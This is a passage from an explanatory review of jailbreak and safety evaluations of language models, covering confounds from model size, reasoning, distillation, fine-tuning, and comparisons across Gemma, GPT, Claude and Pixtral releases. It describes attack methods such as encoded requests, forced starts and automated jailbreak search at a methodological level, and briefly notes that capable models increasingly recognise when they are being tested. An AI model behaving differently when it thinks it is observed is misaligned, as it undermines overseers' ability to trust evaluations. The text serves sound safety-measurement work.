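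Pal's comparison also doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters ran as 4-bit copies on a local processor, while the larger ones ran on hosted services with other decoding settings. Pal didn't run any model both ways, which would have shown how much this mattered. Size also didn't reliably predict an individual model's jailbreak rate. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a rate of 25.4%, while Mixtral, with 47 billion, had a rate of 41.0%.

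Two other studies give little support to a simple trend with size. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were the mid-sized ones, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but with only seven models this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

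### Comparing models with different starting rates

In Pal's results, the jailbreak templates raised the smallest Qwen model's rate by 59 points and the largest one's by only 11. This doesn't necessarily mean that the attack weakened the small model more, because the two started from different rates. Pal therefore also compared the change in log-odds:

shift = ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

Here p₁ is the success rate for plain requests and p₂ is the rate with the jailbreak. The shift was 2.90 for the smallest Qwen model and 2.06 for the largest, so the jailbreak multiplied the odds of success by about 18 and 8, respectively. All twelve models had shifts between 1.7 and 2.9, a much narrower range than the differences in percentage points suggest.

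This measure has its own weakness, because when only 1.8% of plain requests succeed, a few errors by the judge can change the starting odds a lot. Pal calculates that a false positive rate just above 1.8% would account for every apparent success on plain requests to the best models.

### When a weak model looks safe

A small model can resist an encoded attack because it can't decode the request, whereas a larger model that decodes it gets the same score only if it refuses.

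Useless answers cause a similar problem if the judge scores usefulness rather than willingness. A small model that agrees to 60 of 100 harmful requests but gives only 25 usable answers looks safer than a large model that agrees to 35 and gives 33 usable ones. This could explain some of the rise with size in Wu and colleagues' results, because HarmBench's classifier checks for an actual example of the harmful behaviour.

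Judges can also make the opposite mistake and count a confused reply as harmful. Pal checked for this by subtracting every unclear reply from the successes, the harshest possible correction. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones, so the overall gap remained. But Phi-3.5-mini fell to 16.2%, so how it compares with the large models depends on how the judge treated unclear replies.

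A tester can measure directly whether a small model understands an attack prompt by applying the same attack to harmless requests. If the model can't answer those either, its low attack success rate is not evidence of good safety training.

### Reasoning on and off

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with written reasoning on and off, using the same weights in both modes. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* did the same with three sizes and 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and Li and colleagues used SORRY-Bench. The table shows the percentage of final answers that each study's judge considered harmful:

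| Study | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3 8B | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 30.9 | 41.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| | Qwen3 32B | 7.0 | 13.3 |
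| | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| | GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 |

The three studies used different prompts and judges, so their safety levels aren't comparable, but reasoning made every Qwen3 model in the table somewhat less safe. The change for Latif and colleagues' 8B model was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). Reasoning made GLM-4.5-Air safer, so the effect isn't common to all reasoning models.

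*SafeRBench* (2025) reports conflicting results even for Qwen3, with reasoning making the smallest and largest models riskier but the middle sizes safer. Its scores cover the level of risk and how easily someone could act on an answer, as well as refusals, so the different scoring may explain part of the disagreement.

The results depend heavily on whether the judge reads the reasoning. For the four models in Li and colleagues' part of the table, the average rate rose from 9.3% to 10.8% when only the final answer counted, and to 16.3% when harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer counted. The higher figure matters when users can read the reasoning, as they can with open models, but it may be somewhat too high because the judge sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

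Reasoning gave clearer protection against forced starts. The strongest version of this attack had a success rate on AdvBench of 0% against GPT-OSS-120B with reasoning and 35.2% without it. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider after a harmful opening. Their overall score uses the most successful attack on each dataset, so this protection helps to explain why they ranked three reasoning models as the safest of the 32, even though they found that reasoning often made models less safe without such an attack. GPT-OSS has no ordinary setting for turning reasoning off, so the researchers edited the prompt to suppress it, but the 20B model still reasoned in one of their examples.

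Ri and colleagues also tested harmless requests. They collected 32 answers per prompt in each mode from four models and compared the majority outcomes. These stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. None of the four improved on both kinds of request, so reasoning mainly changed how readily they refused.

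The comparison is much weaker when the two versions have separate weights. Latif and colleagues compared the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B, which share a base model. The Think version gave more harmful answers than the Instruct version on SORRY-Bench (7.6% versus 3.9%) and on AILuminate, another safety benchmark (15.3% versus 9.8%). But the developers trained the two versions on different data with different objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause.

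Missing answers can also distort a test of a reasoning model. VibeThinker-3B, a small model specialised for reasoning, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate's prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were harmful. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the harmful rate to 11.7%.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The student may train on the teacher's written answers or learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combined the second method with ordinary training on reference answers:

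loss = ½ × (error on the reference answer) + ½ × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. If all the examples are harmless, neither term increases when the student stops refusing harmful requests. The student can therefore gain the teacher's abilities without learning the teacher's refusals, and can lose some of its own. Developers may not notice this, because evaluations of students usually focus on abilities, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

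Budathoki and colleagues distilled three safety-trained students from larger models of the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. They also trained copies on the same data without a teacher. The table shows attack success rates (%) for training in each model's usual chat format:

| Student | Test | Before | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
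| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distillation increased every rate, but imitating the teacher often wasn't the cause. In copies trained without a teacher, further training on harmless data raised the rate at least as much as distillation did for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. The teacher seems to have added to the increase mainly for Llama on HarmBench.

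The format of the training examples also mattered. When the researchers removed the markers that separate chat turns, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench after distillation was 19.2% instead of 51.4%. They attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. But the rate was only 18.3% when the student used the chat format and the teacher didn't, so the combination of the two formats seems to matter more than the student's format alone.

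Li and colleagues report a larger loss in a model that people download. An attack that adds misleading text to the end of a request succeeded on AdvBench 7.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 58.6% of the time against DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama model. DeepSeek lists Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the starting point, so this isn't quite a before-and-after test. It is also an extreme case. Under a similar attack on SORRY-Bench, 7.5% of the answers from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen3-8B were harmful, compared with 12.6% for the original Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

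A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests that students can magnify a teacher's small weaknesses. Jailbreaks succeeded against its teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time. The paper also suggests that students may have become less safe because they forgot their earlier safety training, which would fit the results Budathoki and colleagues got without a teacher.

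### Fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths problems, sentiment classification and code. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the finding to more model families and to biomedicine, finance and law.

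Models that people publish and use vary much more. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited derivatives of two small models on Hugging Face. The eight models counted as derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct lost an average of 4.9 points on a safety score, but one of them was the original pretrained model, which never had the instruct version's safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and about two thirds of that comes from one model that lost 14.2. One derivative gained 6.2 points.

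On average, the four derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B gained 0.7 points in safety, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. The derivative with the largest safety gain, 18.5 points, had a 29.7-point drop in acceptance rate. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't represent the models on Hugging Face as a whole.

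Medical models vary just as widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries. The rate was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical model based on that Llama model, and 4.8% for another medical fine-tune. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, compared two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 for Qwen3 to 4.50 for II-Medical at 8B, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32B.

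However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting model, while three other medical families were less safe. This study tested control of a healthcare robot rather than answers to medical questions. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model safer at one task and less safe at another, so the model needs testing on the task it will perform.

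Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same kinds of data that had weakened open models, and found that it became less harmful. OpenAI's log recorded a safety evaluation during the process, and the company may have added other protections. The result therefore applies to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and can't show how the data alone would have changed the weights.

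### Controls for each factor

A fair test of any of these factors needs a second model that shares everything except the factor itself. Researchers can't always build one, but even a partial control can rule out some explanations:

| Factor | What often changes with it | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Training data and method, numerical precision, decoding settings, ability to understand the attack | Train several sizes on the same data with the same safety recipe, and repeat each run. Use the same precision for all sizes. Put harmless requests through the same attacks. |
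| Reasoning | Post-training data, token limits, the text that the judge reads | Use the same weights in both modes. Allow enough tokens to finish, and report missing answers. Score the reasoning and the final answer separately. |
| Distillation | Further training, the format of the examples, the starting model | Test the student's exact starting checkpoint. Train one copy on the same prompts without a teacher, and another with safety examples added. |
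| Fine-tuning | Subject matter, format, the provider's protections, random seed | Test the exact starting checkpoint. Train copies on the same amount of harmless data from another subject, with several seeds. Include harmless requests and the task the model is for. |

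## Comparing successive releases

Testers can compare a fine-tuned copy with its known starting checkpoint. A new release rarely has such a baseline, because its developer may have changed the data, architecture, size and safety training all at once. Outsiders can run the same attacks on both releases to learn whether they succeed more often on the newer one, but can seldom determine which change was responsible.

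*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Shang, Wei and Bai, 2025) tested whether newer versions are safer, using open families such as Llama and Mistral and closed models such as GPT-4. Two studies from 2026, one of Google's Gemma models and one of four commercial families, show how much the answer depends on what counts as a successful attack.

### Four releases of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra tested one chat model from each of four Gemma releases published between 2024 and 2026. Mitra used an automated search to find jailbreaks rather than testing a fixed list. The search starts from HarmBench's 400 requests and repeatedly alters and recombines attacks. It keeps the highest-scoring attack for each combination of attack strategy (such as role-play), encoding (if any) and type of harm. Mitra ran three searches against each model, each making about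 10,000 attempts.

A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the responses. An attack counted as successful if the tested model didn't refuse and the judge labelled the response harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in the finished grid that succeeded, so a rate of 33.7% means the search found a working attack for about a third of the combinations, not that a third of harmful requests would succeed.

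| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Non-refusal rate after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Success rate of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

All three searches against Gemma 3 had higher success rates (32.9% to 35.2%) than any search against Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). Mitra calls the pattern directional because, with only three searches per model, even complete separation can't reach statistical significance.

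The plain requests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the number of searches. Mitra sent each model the 400 HarmBench requests without an attack, and about 45 succeeded against Gemma 3 and 21 against Gemma 2. Even without pairing the results, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests. Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable release on this static list, although Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely.

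### What the correction changed

The first version of the Gemma study counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so it reported the second row of the table as attack success rates. The November 2026 version also required the response to be harmful, and dropped the claims of statistical significance that had come from a programming error. Gemma 3 is still the most vulnerable release and Gemma 4 the least, but several other conclusions changed.

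Gemma 2 no longer looks like a clear improvement on Gemma 1. The gap between them falls from 13.9 points to 2.3 when a non-refusal counts only if it is harmful. The first version, which counted every non-refusal, also reported a 100% success rate for copyright requests on every release. The corrected rates are 16% to 34%, because most of those responses were judged harmless.

The search probably increases the number of harmless non-refusals. It scores a refusal 0, a relevant but harmless response 0.3, and a relevant and harmful response 1, so when it can't find a harmful response for a cell, it keeps an attack that only avoids a refusal. Mitra notes that a search aimed only at harmful responses might give different rates.

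The corrected rates still depend on the judge. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, reviewed 52 high-scoring responses. It agreed with 34 of the smaller judge's 46 "harmful" labels (74%). The two models agreed on 18 of 21 cybercrime responses but only 5 of 10 copyright responses. Over the whole sample, their agreement about harm was barely better than chance (κ = 0.15), although they nearly always agreed about refusals.

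The difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would disappear if all the successes the judge counted for Gemma 2 were real but only 56% of those it counted for Gemma 3 were (19.0 / 33.7). This ignores any successes the judge missed. The audit was too small to rule out such an uneven judging error for each release.

### Old attacks on new releases

Mitra replayed the attacks found on each release against the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% produced a harmful response. The table gives the range for three of the target models, with the plain-request rate for comparison:

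| Replayed on | Harmful responses | Non-refusals | Plain requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% | 4.6% |

The correction made the most difference here. By the stricter definition, hardly any of the attacks carried over to Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, whereas about half would appear to if every non-refusal were counted as a success.

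The replayed attacks did no better overall than plain requests, and did worse on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The comparison is rough because the grid has a different mix of subjects and many of its attacks use encodings. Still, it suggests that the replayed attacks had lost most of their effect, and that some of the remaining successes came from requests the target would have answered anyway.

The replay rates also include attacks that never worked on the original target. Of the attacks found on Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 itself and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4. So at most about 7% (2.4 / 33.7) of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

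The attacks probably failed on other releases because they depended on the details of one set of weights. The search kept the best of thousands of attempts, each judged on a single response, so some of the attacks it kept were probably fragile. Fixes to old weaknesses can't explain why newer attacks also failed on older releases, because Google can't have trained Gemma 1 to resist attacks that someone found on Gemma 4 two years later.

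Old attacks are still worth replaying on new releases, even though transfer between Gemma releases was low. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that a known attack on an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Why Gemma 3 might have become more vulnerable

Each release is also larger than the last, but a steady effect of size can't explain the whole pattern, since the success rate rose between 9 and 12 billion parameters and fell between 12 and 31 billion.

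Gemma 3 was the first release that could process images, and Mitra's main hypothesis is that the necessary changes to its architecture may have disrupted safety training on text. Gemma 4 can process images too and had the lowest rate, so image processing doesn't have to make a model less safe. Mitra's other possible explanations are problems in the training data, changes to preference training, and greater capability, which could give the search more to exploit.

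The results by type of harm help a little:

| Type of harm | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Cybercrime and misinformation account for nearly all of the increase from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The changes in the other five types of harm, two of which are not in the table, roughly cancel out. If the new architecture had damaged refusal in general, we might expect a broader increase. A change in the training data or policy for those two subjects seems at least as plausible, but some of these rates varied greatly between searches, and we can't determine the cause from this study.

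Testing more than one size from each release would help. For example, Google published 27-billion-parameter versions of both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and comparing those would remove the difference in size. Isolating the effect of image training would require two models that differ only in that respect. Google could train such a pair, but outsiders can't get one from the published releases.

### Two generations rated by people

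Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used human raters instead of a judge model. They tested two generations from each of four families: GPT-4o and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, and Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 prompts in pairs, one version with an image and the other with only text. Annotators rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings.

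Attack success rates rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The GPT rate went from 19% to 27%, a relative increase of about 40%.

Some of the published figures contradict each other. Ford and colleagues state that GPT's rate rose by 18 points for prompts with images and fell by 4 points for text-only prompts. Their main text and appendix give different starting rates:

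| Prompts | GPT-4o, main text | GPT-4o, appendix | GPT-5 | Stated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an image | 6.7% | 9% | 27% | +18 points |
| Text only | 4.3% | 30% | 26% | −4 points |

The text-only rate rose by about 22 points according to the main text's figures, but the appendix figures give the stated fall of 4 points. The appendix also agrees with the statistical model, in which text-only prompts drew more harmful responses from GPT-4o than prompts with images did, so its figures are probably correct. Anyone who quoted the main text's figures would report a sharp decline in safety instead of the slight improvement the researchers found.

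### What counted as harmful

The definition of success matters as much for these ratings as it did for Gemma. For seven of the eight models, the appendix's attack success rate matches the share of individual ratings above 1. A single annotator's rating of 2 therefore adds to the rate, although Ford and colleagues define 2 as "minor, negligible impact". The published counts also allow a stricter measure that includes only ratings of 3 (moderately harmful) or higher:

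| Family | Rated 2 or higher, older → newer | Rated 3 or higher, older → newer | Outright refusals, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o by the stricter measure. Its overall rate was higher only because it gave more responses that annotators considered mildly harmful, while the share rated extremely harmful fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude's rate rose by both measures, but by much less on the stricter one.

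Refusals may explain why the GPT models differ in this way. Annotators marked nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's ratings as outright refusals, and almost none of GPT-5's. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where earlier models would have refused. A partial answer gives an annotator more to object to than a one-line refusal, so the rise in mild ratings may be a side effect of this training. When GPT-4o did engage with a prompt, 52% of its ratings were 2 or higher, compared with 27% for GPT-5.

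Ford and colleagues' own counts don't support their explanation that Claude's low rates of harmful responses come from frequent refusals. In the first phase, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus refused far more often than Claude. In the second, Claude refused outright only 1.4% of the time and still had the lowest rate of harmful responses.

### When the annotators change too

Ford and colleagues used 17 annotators for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. Their statistical model includes 29 annotators, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group was stricter, the newer models would look worse even if their responses were no more harmful.

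The statistical model allows for differences between annotators, but it can't fully separate the effect of a stricter group of annotators from that of a more harmful generation of models when the two changed together. Its standard errors reflect this. For prompts with images, the standard errors on the log-odds scale are about 0.06 to 0.07 for comparisons between GPT-4o and the other older models, and about 0.24 for comparisons between GPT-4o and the newer models.

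The two groups of annotators could have differed mainly in how they treated borderline responses. A uniformly stricter second group wouldn't explain why the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell. Annotators disagreed most often about whether a response deserved a 1 or a 2, the boundary that decides whether it counts as a success. They gave identical ratings 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 62% for GPT-5.

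A fairly easy solution would have been to mix some of the older models' responses into the second phase without identifying them. If the new annotators rated those responses more harshly than the first group had, the researchers could have estimated the difference and corrected for it.

The 82,256 ratings also come from far fewer independent prompts. Treating each of the 363 pairs as one trial gives a cautious 95% margin of about 6 points for the change in GPT's rate, 5 for Claude's and 7 for the other two. By this rough calculation, the increases for GPT and Claude are larger than the choice of prompts would usually produce by chance. Pixtral's decrease is borderline, and Qwen's is well within the margin.

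Two of the family comparisons involve more than a new release. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. All the tests used the companies' services, so changes in filters could also have affected the results.

### Reading a developer's version table

Developers often compare releases in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. They can test old and new models with the same prompts and grader, so a change of annotators doesn't affect the comparison. But they also choose the tests, which is a reason to read their comparison tables carefully.

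OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card, compares several models that served as ChatGPT's default or replaced it. The scores below are the share of responses that didn't violate OpenAI's policies, so higher is better:

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
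| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |

Only the scores for non-violent crime rise with every version. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June model on gore and sexual content, with no significant difference on the other subjects.

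Whether a release looks better or worse can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. On gore, GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 16 points over the original GPT-5.5 Instant but declined by 6 points from the June update that it replaced. The second comparison is the relevant one for a ChatGPT user whose model changed in August.

The table doesn't give sample sizes, but some can be guessed from the scores. All the extremism scores match three, four or five failures in 53 conversations. If the sample size was 53, the decline from 0.943 to 0.906 came from two more failures, which is well within chance. A multiple of 53 would also fit, so this is a guess, but it shows that a score given to three decimal places can still be imprecise.

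OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, which could favour newer models. The older models are at the same disadvantage as the source model in a replay test. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the prompts are deliberately difficult.

A separate set of tests covered users under 18. The score for conversations about eating disorders rose from 0.635 for the June model to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.937 to 0.921. OpenAI describes none of the differences in this set as statistically significant. If a gain of 0.173 isn't significant, the test may have been too small to detect a serious decline.

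In longer simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so both results could be right.

According to the system card, OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and other protections that surround the model in ChatGPT, so they measure the model itself. The card also advises against comparing scores from different system cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and prompts change over time. An apparent safety improvement from one card to the next could therefore come from a new grader rather than a safer model.

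### How much effort it takes to break each release

OpenAI's jailbreak test measures how well a model resists attacks as the attacker's budget grows. The attacks take several turns and adapt to the model's responses. OpenAI expects results to vary more at high budgets because the grader, like the model, must avoid mistakes on every attempt. It found GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to recent predecessors and described the results as "directional rather than definitive".

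OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for an October update to those models. According to a Chinese news report on the card by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, at every attack budget tested. This is more convincing than an advantage at one budget, because the order of two models can reverse as attempts increase.

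The same report gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 0.980 for safely handling requests related to severe biological and chemical threats, up from 0.954 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 4.6% to 2.0%. In cybersecurity, the new models scored about the same as the old ones.

The near-perfect results for prompt injection call for more caution. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on one test and 97.13% on another. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, played a part in both these tests and the training meant to make the models resist such attacks, according to 鲍. If the test attacks resembled the training attacks, the scores may overstate how well the model would resist other kinds of attack. OpenAI also found that more capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would behave the same way in ordinary use.

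The time experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from minutes to hours. The institute thinks such improvements depend more on the effort developers put into safeguards than on how capable their models are. If so, a more capable release won't necessarily be harder to jailbreak.

### Several models under one name

The version table also shows how much a model can change without getting a new name. With the May update, GPT-5.5 Instant's score rose from 0.604 to 0.797 for gore and by 15 points for sexual content. The change in the gore score was much larger than that between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol. A study that recorded only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore report very different results depending on the month of the test.

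Such updates are common. In October 2025, OpenAI changed how GPT-5 responded to people in emotional distress, again without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* was published in September 2026, when the models were announced, and the October system card covers an update to both models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, about three weeks later.

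Two models can share a name at the same time. When OpenAI introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, the July version remained in use in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The system card distinguishes them by month. Someone who found a difference between "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and in Codex might have attributed it to the system prompt or the tools, when the models were different.

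System cards change as well. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added new results for the model in an appendix. Two people may therefore accurately cite different numbers from the same card.

These problems are easier to handle if testers save the prompts and complete responses, along with the model's dated identifier, before the model changes. They can then judge the old responses again with a new grader, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. A tester who saved only the old success rate can't tell later whether the model or the measurement changed.
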